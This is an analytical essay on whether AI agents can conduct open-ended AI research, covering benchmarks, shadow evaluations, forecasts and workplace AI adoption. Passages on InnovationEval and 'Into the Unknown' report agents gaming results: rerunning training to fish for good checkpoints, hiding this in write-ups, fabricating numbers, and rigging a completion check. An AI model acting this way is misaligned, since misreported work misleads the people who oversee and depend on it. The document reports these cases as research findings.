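Most tests of AI's research ability give an agent a task and a budget, and a program scores the result. In PostTrainBench, for instance, agents have a fixed time to improve small language models, and their score depends on how well the models then answer questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) called such tests objective, repeatable and cheap to run on a large scale, but the tests leave out open-ended work.

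A recent example is FrontierML, which the company Induction Labs published in October 2026. It has 21 tasks, in areas such as training language models, vision and audio, and games. The agent gets a computer for 12 hours, a few sample problems, and $10, $50 or $200 for compute and data. It can choose its own method, and must submit a working model, which the testers try on problems that the agent hasn't seen. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 481*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, compared the best models with a human researcher, and EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) added the score for $50:

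| Budget per task | Human researcher | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 56.0 | 45.4 | 25.5 |
| $50 | – | 52.4 | – |
| $200 | 66.1 | 58.8 | 29.6 |

The human is still ahead, but Opus 5.5 made better use of the extra money. Raising the budget from $10 to $200 increased its score by 13.4 points, compared with 10.1 for the human and 4.1 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable model. These gains are more interesting than the scores themselves because knowing what to spend money on is part of a researcher's job.

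A startup called Synthetic Sciences released a different benchmark, also named FrontierML, in November 2026. It has 25 research problems and is somewhat closer to real research, because the agents can't see how the testers will judge the final result and have to devise their own ways to measure progress. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score, 0.523, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026). None of the five models reached the "high-performance" level on any problem.

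Meta and four universities used an even higher standard in Mini-Frontier-Lab, which they released on 6 December 2026. Its 29 tasks cover much of the work of building a language model, from the first stage of training to running the finished assistant. Each takes between three and fourteen hours on eight powerful chips. Faisal (2026) reported in *Meta Hands AI Agents the Keys to an AI Lab* that Fable 5.2 matched the human experts' result in only 2 of its 58 attempts (3.4%), and that no other agent did so more than once. On average, though, GPT-6.2 Astra closed 44% of the gap between the starting point and the experts' result. In a separate challenge, five of seven agents trained a working chat model from scratch in about 54 hours.

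Agents have come closer to matching people on tasks where they can try repeatedly and track their score. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the aim is to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 models, though not the newest ones. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, closed 82% of the gap to the human record in just under nine days. About half of that progress came on the first day, which fits the apple-picking model well.

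These scores are hard to convert into a speed of research. Closing 44% of a gap doesn't mean doing 44% of an expert's job, because the rest may be much harder, or may be the part that makes the work useful. METR (2026) pointed out that most such benchmarks have no human results for comparison, or only results from people who had 8 or 40 hours. The problems are also often unlike the work at leading AI companies, and the testers have already chosen the question. Agents did badly when Kirgis and colleagues used shadow evaluations to test them on open-ended research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) gave an early answer of no.

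### The companies' own figures

AI companies can see how their own researchers use AI, which outsiders can't, but their figures measure quite different things.

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. A few years ago, people wrote nearly all of them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how staff went from copying code snippets from a chatbot to using agents that write and edit whole files. The 90% figure is probably accurate, since companies can get into legal trouble for false statements in such filings. But it measures only code contributions, and engineers still spend time deciding what to build and reviewing the result.

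The amount of code is an even worse guide to progress. According to the filing, daily code contributions per engineer were more than 45 times the 2024 level. Nobody thinks Anthropic's research is going 45 times as fast, and the engineers' estimate of a fourfold gain in April was probably too high.

Anthropic's estimate of who leads the work is more relevant. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still led about three quarters of the work and supervised the rest. The estimate also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it isn't obvious what should count as leading a project. But if Claude's share keeps rising this fast for another year, people will lead only a small part of the research.

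There is also some evidence about judgment. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of Claude models with human researchers on decisions that came up during AI research. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. If taste is the bottleneck, it may not remain one. But a single decision is much easier than a long project, because the researcher has already noticed that there is a decision to make.

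Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, reported OpenAI's November 2026 figures for whole tasks. According to these figures, agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference (running a model after training). OpenAI said people were still central to developing AI.

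A success rate of 46% could save researchers a lot of time or hardly any, depending on how quickly they can tell that an attempt has failed and try again. If finding the mistake in a three-hour task takes three hours, they could have done the task themselves in that time. OpenAI evidently finds its agents worth paying for. In July it said that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, and by November some researchers' agents were costing up to $23,000 a day.

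### Proofs that a computer can check

The best evidence of what AI can achieve comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, and mathematicians had tried to prove it since 1859. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean community certified it the next day.

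Three days after the proof came out, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem from the late 1970s about which calculations are too hard to do efficiently. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months. That was more than mathematicians had resolved between 1992 and 2025.

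These results rule out some reasons for doubting that AI could automate its own research. AI can do original work, keep a very long argument consistent, and solve problems that defeated the best people in a field for more than a century. Anyone who thinks AI research is too difficult for AI would have to explain why it is harder than proving the Riemann hypothesis.

But success is harder to define and check in AI research than in mathematics, which matters for the loop. Lean can check a step in a proof with very little computation, and its answer is certain. Testing an idea for training a language model may take many chips several days, and the result can depend on luck or on the size of the model. A famous conjecture also has a precise criterion for success, whereas AI researchers often have to work out what to measure, and whether a disappointing result means that the idea was bad or that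 they tested it badly.

The mathematical results are therefore most informative about the parts of AI research that resemble mathematics, such as making a known algorithm run faster. AI will very likely become extremely good at those. In September, two months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Cunningham and colleagues described a similar possibility, in which AI solves long-standing mathematical puzzles but makes slow progress in messier fields. AI has now solved such puzzles, but it is much less clear whether its progress on the messier parts of AI research will be slow.

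### What forecasters expect

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he wrote in his essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics.

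Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. That is a high probability for something so drastic within about two years, but his median estimate for full automation was 2040, more than a decade away.

Other forecasts vary just as widely. In August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that by 2029 effective compute, which combines compute and better software, would be growing three times as fast. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, gave 8%. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. Clark works for a company that is trying to build such systems, but he sees more of the evidence than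 most forecasters do. The 2025 forecasts are probably too low, because Todd found that forecasters of almost every kind had underestimated AI's progress since then.

Clark's 60% and Erdil's 20% have almost the same deadline, but Clark's is for an AI that can build its successor and Erdil's is for an explosion. Such an AI would have automated the research, while an explosion also requires each round of improvement to come faster than the last. If b is larger than a, or if there aren't enough chips for the experiments, Clark could be right about 2028 without an explosion.

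## Can AI agents carry out open-ended research?

By November 2026, AI agents could do nearly all of the practical work in a research project, but they rarely produced research that experts thought worth publishing. The most detailed study of why comes from CRUX, the project through which STABL plans to test agents. In August 2026, Kirgis and colleagues, who include all three of STABL's founders, reported giving two agents six days each to answer the main question of an unpublished AI paper. The agents needed almost no help with the engineering, but the experts who graded their papers rejected both.

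### Why the CRUX team wanted a new test

Tests with a fixed score leave out much of what researchers do, including noticing that an approach has failed and starting again. Some developers have instead tested their systems by submitting AI-written papers to conferences, where the reviewers don't know who wrote them. In 2025, one of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored high enough for a workshop to accept it. A major language conference accepted a paper by another system, Zochi, though people helped prepare the manuscript.

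Kirgis and colleagues don't think an acceptance proves much. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Generating papers is also cheap, so a developer can submit many and mention only those that are accepted. If reviewers mistakenly accept one weak paper in ten, someone who submits 20 weak papers has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance.

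### How a shadow evaluation works

In a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the main question of a paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors grade the result. The agent can't look up the answer and can't have learned it in training, and the graders have spent months on the question. The idea came from the study's coauthors at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

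The CRUX team used two papers that their authors had submitted to NeurIPS 2026:

- The Personas paper asks whether a language model's personality consists of separate traits, such as caution or cheerfulness, that developers can measure and adjust by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute is one of its authors.
- The TabPFN paper is about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as hospital records. These models can become unreliable without warning when new data differ from the examples they started with. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and colleagues wanted an alarm that would go off only when accuracy had really dropped.

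The authors wrote their question without hinting at a promising approach, and helped choose a budget large enough to answer it. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold that works with models from different companies. It had $3,000 to spend on the model, additional credit for GPUs (the chips that run AI experiments), a cloud computer and full web access. It could check its spending and remaining time at any point.

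The agent could also start subagents, separate runs of the model that take on part of the work. One subagent acted as a conference reviewer and saw only the finished paper. The team also told the agents to get reviews from three outside AI tools. At the end, the original authors filled in the kind of form they would use for a conference submission.

The team intervened three times. It fixed an OpenClaw bug that kept crashing the session. It extended the five-day deadline by a day because both agents had submitted drafts that their own reviewer rated "Weak Reject", along with a list of what they would do with more time. It also asked for a rewrite because the papers were almost impossible to follow. The bad grades can't be due to these interventions, which all helped the agents.

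### What the agents produced

David Africa gave the Personas agent's paper 2 out of 6, a "Reject". Nguyen gave the TabPFN agent's paper 1 out of 6, a "Strong Reject".

Nguyen objected mainly to the agent's reasoning. The agent tested a few signals from the model's inner workings that might reveal trouble, found that none did, and concluded that no internal signal could. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy, though in Nguyen's experience those particular signals don't work. The agent also proposed an alarm that didn't use the inner workings. On artificial data it beat two established methods, scoring 0.76 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On real data it scored only 0.60, and Nguyen thought the method largely repeated earlier work.

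David Africa found the other paper's experiments "bizarre" and its choice of traits hard to justify. The agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as formal writing, then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words. A model could therefore score highly just by repeating vocabulary from its training.

Both experts were impressed by the literature reviews, and the agents' first hypotheses resembled the experts' own early ideas. One result from the Personas agent surprised David Africa. Earlier research had found that training a model on harmful answers in one narrow area can make it behave badly in general, but the agent found that training a model only on the style of such answers didn't have this effect.

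The agents did much better at the engineering than at the science. They ran hundreds of experiments, sent drafts for review by email and on the web, and produced complete manuscripts. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, the TabPFN agent diagnosed and fixed the problem. The OpenClaw bug was the only technical obstacle either agent failed to overcome.

The team found no sign that the agents had faked results to make their papers look better. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case before the final draft. The agents also dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper's honesty about its limitations.

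### Five recurring failures

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that team members spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs and found the same five problems in both runs.

The agents had poor judgment about what good research requires. They tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and then drew firm conclusions. The Personas agent planned to explore for 42 hours and try three methods. It got some basic positive results from the first method, stopped exploring after five hours, and never tried the other two.

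The agents were also uncreative when something went wrong. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance, and it pointed out many of the faults that the experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. David Africa observed that the Personas agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as it discarded each one.

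The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours. A person might have started again at that point, but the agents didn't backtrack that far. The TabPFN agent used its remaining time, more than 100 hours, to build a case that no approach would work.

The agents used their time and money poorly. The Personas agent spent just over a third of its model budget, and the TabPFN agent spent about 40%. One declared the project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. The team suspects that agents misjudge time because they learned from people's writing. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but it doesn't seem to take this into account.

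Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, and NeurIPS would have rejected them without review for exceeding the nine-page limit. The team had also given each agent one paid review from the best outside tool, but only one agent used it.

Some coauthors attribute these problems to a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into their early conclusions. The cause affects how soon the problems might go away. If an agent is only locked in, handing the question to a fresh copy could help a great deal. The agents could have done this with subagents, but they rarely did.

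### The coauthors' predictions and a second model

Before anyone shared the results, twelve collaborators predicted how the agents would do. Their median estimate was a 30% chance of at least a "weak accept" from the original authors, though one person said 95%. The median was 60% for a more modest success, such as a finding that impressed the reviewer. Most expected any failure to come from a lack of creativity and judgment, and ten of the twelve expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid.

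They were too pessimistic about agents' engineering and honesty. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about likely problems expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve, and seven expected it to cherry-pick results, but the team found neither problem.

The team then repeated the TabPFN experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its Codex scaffold. This agent had the opposite problem with its budget, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It had only a few hundred dollars left when it began writing. It did find and use a dataset with real changes, while the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. But its experiments were still too small, and it made no new contribution. The study gives no expert score for this run, so the comparison depends on the team's own assessment.

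### How much the study can show

Two graded papers are a very small sample. If each agent had the 30% chance the coauthors predicted, both would fail about half the time, so two failures should hardly have changed most of their minds. Someone who thought agents had a 95% chance should be much more surprised. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the failures were consistent across five runs, including two early trials without extended reasoning. They planned to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.

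The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. David Africa's review shows a trace of this in a side comment, marked as something to leave out of a real review, that the agent's paper missed the point of the original one. The team replies that the papers were too poor for bias to have decided the outcome. This is fairly convincing, because the reviewing subagent had no competing paper and raised many of the same objections. But the subagent usually recommended "Weak Reject", so bias could have made the experts' grades somewhat harsher.

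The scaffold is harder to rule out as a cause. The OpenClaw bug forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and each restart erased some of the agent's working memory. The team doubts that this mattered, since both papers were bad in similar ways. However, the run with more restarts got the lower grade, and repeated memory loss would help explain why the agent forgot instructions. The repeat on Codex is stronger evidence against the scaffold as the cause, because most of the same problems appeared without OpenClaw.

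Eight of the twelve collaborators had said in advance that a better scaffold might turn a failure into at least a modest success, and three more were sure that it would. The team had already tried to improve the scaffold after the early trials by asking Claude Fable 5 to fix the problems it could see in the logs. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on a single run and didn't solve the basic problems. Someone else may well build a better scaffold, in which case agents could become much better at research without any improvement in the underlying model.

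The team also couldn't properly test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The team was trying to get access to a version it could use. Anthropic's own researchers presumably don't work under the same limits. The study is therefore evidence about what outsiders could get agents to do in the summer of 2026, and AI companies may already have been further ahead.

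Even a perfect version of the study would leave open how much AI progress depends on this kind of research. Kapoor and Narayanan think that agents could speed up narrow work, such as making existing systems more efficient, without causing explosive progress. They appeal to Amdahl's law, a formula from computing for how much a bottleneck limits the overall gain:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

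Here p is the share of the work that AI can speed up, and s is the factor by which AI speeds it up. Suppose s is 100. If open-ended judgment takes up four fifths of researchers' time, p is 0.2 and research goes only 25% faster. If judgment takes up one fifth, p is 0.8 and research goes almost five times as fast. The founders emphasize the first case, but nobody has measured p well enough to say which is closer to the truth.

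The study also tested complete delegation, in which a researcher hands over a question and comes back six days later. Many forecasts assume that researchers will work this way. But a supervisor who checked in after five hours could have told the Personas agent to try its other two methods. Agents that fail when working alone might still speed up research a lot if people give them a few minutes of guidance a day.

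### Can researchers with a known position convince their opponents?

Members of the core team had publicly argued that an imminent runaway to superintelligence is unlikely, and they say in the paper that this could have affected their work. They chose the papers, designed the set-up and interpreted the logs, and they say they may have noticed failures that fit their expectations more readily than other failures. One core member, Stephan Rabanser, coauthored the original TabPFN paper.

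As safeguards, the team recruited collaborators with different views, recorded their predictions and reported where they disagreed. It also gave the agents generous budgets, tried to fix known weaknesses before the main runs, listed its interventions and published the expert reviews. It released the agents' files and logs, but for one question it withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper because the original paper wasn't public yet. Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences funded the project, and OpenAI provided credits for testing GPT-5.6 Sol.

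These measures should persuade most opponents that the agents wrote bad papers. Anyone who disagrees can read the reviews and at least one of the papers. The agents' success at engineering is also more believable because the team reported it despite its doubts about RSI.

The safeguards are less helpful for determining why the agents failed or whether the same thing will happen next year. A person who expects recursive self-improvement (RSI) soon could accept every fact in the study and still think better training will fix the problems within months. Publishing the logs won't resolve disagreement about what future training will achieve.

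Kapoor and Narayanan want future core teams to include "adversarial collaborators", people who disagree with them and help run the study. This would be the most useful safeguard, especially if those people also chose some of the questions. Before the agents start, both sides could then write down what result would change their minds. Until that happens, the best check on CRUX is whether groups without the same reputation get similar results.

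### Rediscovering a human idea

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran one such check, called InnovationEval. It asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a method for improving a language model after its initial training. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published, in which the model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the published method.

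GPT-5.6 Sol's method produced 35% of the human method's gain by a generous estimate, but it also made training much slower. Owen put the figure at 15% after accounting for the slowdown. The improvement seems to have come from older methods that the model had learned in training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement, though Anthropic's limits on its AI research abilities may partly explain this.

Both agents made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs so that one would eventually score well by chance, and according to the logs, they knew this was misleading. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It barely mentioned the reruns in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left its own out.

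Newer models didn't match the human paper, even though they had probably seen it in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the human method without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to build the method but gave up after several bad results. The agents therefore had trouble carrying out a known idea as well as coming up with ideas.

InnovationEval covers a single task, so it is no broader than CRUX. But it used different models and a different method, and nobody had to judge whether a paper was interesting. Its result makes CRUX's graders or scaffold a less likely cause of the failures.

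### Papers that scientists asked for

A much larger test covers other sciences. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, what research they would like someone to do next. The 15 resulting problems are in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and about half are exploratory. In one, the agent has to work out which experiments would show how much noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its answer becomes useless.

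For each problem, the scientist listed the conditions a good paper would have to meet, and the agents saw them in advance. A paper had to be honest, complete and good enough to meet the scientist's standard. Nine agents wrote 135 papers with no time limit, and none met all the conditions. Only one was both honest and complete, and 114 failed the honesty check. The most common faults were descriptions that didn't match the code, numbers that contradicted the records, and claims about work the agent had never done.

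Under the all-or-nothing standard, a single missing log could fail a paper, and 128 of the 135 had inadequate files or records. But paperwork wasn't the only problem, since 83 papers missed the scientific targets. The agents also behaved much as they had in CRUX. The researchers sampled 64 logs and found that agents checked their own work too leniently in 58 and failed to backtrack in 34. In one case, Fable 5 left four planned experiments off its schedule and then used that schedule to check that it had finished, so the check reported 41 out of 41.

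CRUX found no deception by Claude Opus 4.8, but all 15 of the model's papers in *Into the Unknown* failed the honesty check. Twelve had numbers that contradicted the evidence. The CRUX agents were told to double-check their subagents' work, which may have helped. A long list of specific checks may also find problems that people miss when they read logs. Either way, CRUX doesn't show that agents' research papers are generally honest.

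### Papers on topics of the agents' choice

Agents also struggle when they can choose their own question. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a broad topic in computer science, such as computer vision, and let them do the rest. The test, called ResearchArena, used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, all older than the models in CRUX. The agents produced 117 papers for about $9 each, and the researchers judged none good enough for a top conference.

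The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI reviewer that saw only the papers, rated them much more favorably. It gave Claude's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, compared with 5.59 for human papers that a leading conference had accepted and 5.34 for ones it had rejected. When AI reviewers could also see the code and logs, Claude's average fell by 0.85 points. The Stanford reviewer was not very discerning, and would have accepted 52% of the human papers that the conference rejected. The CRUX agents had also used it. It recommended accepting early drafts of their papers, and both agents cited this in their final reports, although their other reviews were much more negative.

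The most favorable account of fully automated papers comes from the makers of a system called FARS. Experts reviewed 140 of its 166 papers, and *FARS* (2026) describes the output as "occasionally strong". Occasional strong papers could be valuable if they were easy to find among the rest. Cottereau, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field up to June 2026 in *AI for Auto-Research* and concluded that such systems didn't yet consistently meet the standard of major conferences.

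### Research taste

Agents do better when they only have to propose a study. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, for research proposals about cause and effect in American politics. Their test, SnyderBench, is named after Jim Snyder, a leading political economist and one of Hall's advisers. Doctoral students and AI graders compared each proposal with a summary of one of Snyder's published papers, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly and which study would teach them more about something important.

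GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Starting in January 2026, the designs of almost all new frontier models beat Snyder's more than half the time. The newer models had learned to look for natural experiments, in which an outside event affects one group and not another. But the graders still usually thought Snyder had chosen better questions.

Snyder's side had some disadvantages. Many of the papers were decades old, and the models had read summaries of 22 of them as examples. Nobody carried out the proposed studies, so a design could have looked good even if the data it needed didn't exist. The result about questions is also uncertain because the human graders didn't consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether people value a research question partly because a person came up with it. If experts can't agree on what makes a research question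 good, it will be hard to train a model to ask good ones and equally hard to show that it can't.

Hall and Myers also cite a claim that contrasts with CRUX's results. In October 2026, P-Zero reported that AI's "experimental research taste" had doubled every three months since December 2025 and was better than a human expert baseline. That would be roughly a tenfold increase in ten months. The claim is about AI research, which Hall and Myers consider a much cleaner field than politics.

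P-Zero and CRUX could both be right. The CRUX agents began with hypotheses that experts found sensible and made their worst decisions later, when a result was disappointing and they had to choose between persisting and starting again. Still, if P-Zero is right, AI already has one of the skills that people most often expect to remain human. The founders' argument would then depend more on the difficulty of managing a long project, which companies are working hard to make agents better at.

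### Is there a "growing chasm"?

The gap STABL's founders see between verifiable and open-ended tasks is large. In the autumn that AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, *Into the Unknown* reported that none of its agents had written a follow-up paper that satisfied a scientist.

To know that the gap is growing, though, one would need to measure both sides at least twice, and CRUX measured the open-ended side only once. The verifiable side has certainly moved very fast. But other tests suggest that the open-ended side is moving too. Owen described progress as exceptionally fast, and wrote that recent models were doing far better on InnovationEval's task than models from a year earlier would have. In *Into the Unknown*, newer models met many more of the individual conditions than older ones from the same company:

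| Model | Honesty conditions met | Other conditions met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 84% |

GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its own scores may be too high, but that doesn't explain the improvement in the Claude models. The model that CRUX tested, Opus 4.8, is the weakest of the five on the research conditions, and Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have come out since these agents ran, so CRUX's grades are probably already out of date as a measure of the best agents.

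Whether the gap is growing also depends on the scale. If only a fully successful paper counts, all five models score zero, and the gap widens whenever AI proves another theorem. If partial success counts, the newer models have narrowed it considerably. Neither scale can be compared directly with a score in mathematics. The founders' claim may turn out to be right, but this evidence better supports calling the gap large than calling it growing.

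Agents' performance may also depend more on a task's length than on whether it is verifiable or open-ended. They did badly on InnovationEval, which has a fixed measure of success, but did well on research design in SnyderBench, which doesn't have one. Agents are good at many single steps, including some that need judgment, but they do badly when they have to manage a long series of expensive experiments and decide when to change their approach.

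The gap could close quickly if AI became a reliable judge of research. Companies could then train agents on open-ended work much as they train them on mathematics, by rewarding the attempts the judge approves. The CRUX agents' reviewer correctly rejected their two bad papers, but nobody knows whether it would have recognized a good one.

The founders plan to repeat the shadow evaluations regularly, which would show more directly how fast agents are improving. Each repeat needs new unpublished papers, and some questions will be harder than others, so a better grade might only mean that the questions were easier. *Into the Unknown* avoids this problem by keeping the same 15 questions, but it has published them with its data, and future models may learn from them. The founders will probably need many more than two papers at a time to tell a trend from luck.

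## How fast is AI spreading through work and the economy?

Within four years of ChatGPT's release, AI has reached a large share of workplaces in rich countries. But people use it for only a small part of their working time, and few firms have reorganized around it. Critics of STABL's founders tend to cite the number of people who use AI, while the founders tend to cite how little most of them use it.

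### Four meanings of "adoption"

The number of people who have tried AI is weak evidence for or against STABL's second thesis, which is about changes in how firms work, such as having AI prepare every tax return and paying accountants mainly to check them. An accountant who asked a chatbot one question last spring has tried AI, and a colleague who uses one for ten minutes every Monday is a regular user. Researchers need data on hours of use to distinguish either of them from someone who works with AI all day, but those data don't show whether the firm has changed how it works.

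AI can have a great many users and still save very little time. Suppose half of all workers use AI, each of them uses it in 10% of their hours, and it saves them a quarter of that time:

0.5 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.0125

AI then saves 1.25% of all working time, or an average of half an hour per worker in a 40-hour week. If everyone else started using it in the same way, the saving would double to 2.5%. If the original users quadrupled their hours with AI instead, the saving would reach 5%, but a survey that counts users would show no change.

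Saved time doesn't turn directly into output either. A lawyer who drafts a contract an hour sooner may wait an hour longer for the client. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out work that nobody would have done without AI, such as a website that a café owner makes.

### How much workers use it

In the year to March 2026, 35.9% of Canadian workers used generative AI (tools such as chatbots that produce text, images or code) at work at least once, according to official figures in Canadian HR Reporter's *How many Canadian workers are using GenAI?*. The share was 65.6% in professional, scientific and technical services and 16.3% in accommodation and food services. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of AI's effect on jobs, cites surveys from 2024 and 2025 that found nearly half of US workers had adopted AI.

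Figures for regular use are a little lower. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search site, reported around the start of 2026 that 29% of Canadian workers regularly used AI at work. If this survey is comparable with the official one, most Canadians who try AI at work keep using it.

But such surveys often aren't comparable. Statistics Canada's *Workplace artificial intelligence use* (2026) found that 37% of workers with a degree and 7% of those with a high school education or less had used AI at work over a 12-month period. Those numbers imply an overall rate well below 35.9%, so the agency must have asked about different periods or in different ways.

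Data on working time are scarcer and older. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2025 essay cited an American survey from August 2024 in which 40% of adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. According to the figures Todd used to score forecasts, AI was assisting with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025. If it saved an average of a quarter of the time on those tasks, it would save about 1.4% of all working time, close to the result of the example above.

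AI agents will make hours spent using AI harder to interpret. A programmer might spend ten minutes giving instructions to an agent that then works all night. A survey would record ten minutes of AI use, though the agent may have done more work than the programmer did that day. The share of hours spent using AI was a sensible measure for chatbots, but it could badly understate how much AI is spreading in the next few years.

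### How much firms use it

The most detailed survey of firms in 2026 comes from France. For *AI is gaining ground in French firms*, Genre and Parpais (2026) questioned about 7,000 firms for the Banque de France, the country's central bank, between late February and early April. They found that 67% of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, as did 83% of those with at least 1,000.

Most of this use was light. A firm counted as a user even if it was only experimenting. Of the firms that used AI, 74% used it mainly in support functions such as marketing, administration and accounting, while 14% (roughly one in ten of all firms surveyed) used it mainly to produce their goods or services. Only a quarter of the firms using generative AI used coding tools, agents or similar specialized systems.

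Intensive use was common in only a few industries. A third of firms in information and communication reported it, as did 17% in professional, scientific and technical services. In manufacturing, 6% of firms reported it overall, although 14% of transport equipment makers did. The survey covered industries that make up about half of the French economy and left out retail, wholesale and very small firms.

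The definition of use matters even more for firms than for workers. Iscenko and Millet (2026) put AI adoption among large American firms at 12% in the third quarter of 2025. The reported rate for large French firms half a year later was seven times as high, but the real gap is very unlikely to be that large. A survey that counts experiments will find far more adopters than one that counts only firms using AI to help make their products, and both results can be correct.

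### Is this faster than earlier technologies?

By the usual comparison, AI is spreading much faster than the personal computer did. The same American survey found that 40% of adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while computers took three years to reach 20%. Kapoor and Narayanan objected that this ignores how much people used each technology and what it cost them. A computer was a large purchase for a family in the early 1980s, whereas people can try a chatbot for free on a device they already own.

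A fairer comparison would measure work done. Electricity took most of a decade to supply 5% of factory power, whereas AI assisted with a similar share of work tasks about three years after ChatGPT came out. This suggests that AI is spreading faster than electricity did, though by a smaller margin than the number of users implies. The comparison is crude, because powering a machine isn't like assisting with a task, and the start dates are somewhat arbitrary. It also covers only the early stage of adoption. Electricity took another 20 years to pass half of factory power, and nobody yet knows how long AI will take to assist with half of work tasks.

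Companies have had predictive AI, such as software that forecasts demand or recognizes faulty parts, for much longer than chatbots. Yet only 35% of the firms in the French survey used any non-generative AI, about half as many as used generative AI. Genre and Parpais attribute the difference to how much setup each requires. An employee can start using a chatbot immediately, while predictive AI often needs well-organized data and connections to the firm's other systems.

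This is good evidence for the founders' distinction between early adoption and adaptation. An agent that handles a company's orders also needs access to the company's data and systems. It may therefore spread more like predictive AI than like ChatGPT, unless it can set up most of that access itself.

Among firms that didn't use AI, only 9% cited cost as a reason, while 49% said they had no use for it in mind. Better models might remove this obstacle quickly, since they would have more uses, but it would last longer if managers don't know what AI can already do. Among firms that did use AI, the most common obstacle was a lack of technical skills, and many also mentioned regulation and unreliable results.

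### Productivity

Of the French firms using generative AI, 31% said it had already made them more productive. Those reporting a gain were about a fifth of all firms surveyed, and the figure is based on managers' own impressions. Users of non-generative AI were more likely to report a gain (41%). Genre and Parpais suspect that the gain depends less on having AI than on building it into the firm's work. Their data fit this, but firms with predictive AI also tend to be larger and better organized, and might have become more productive anyway.

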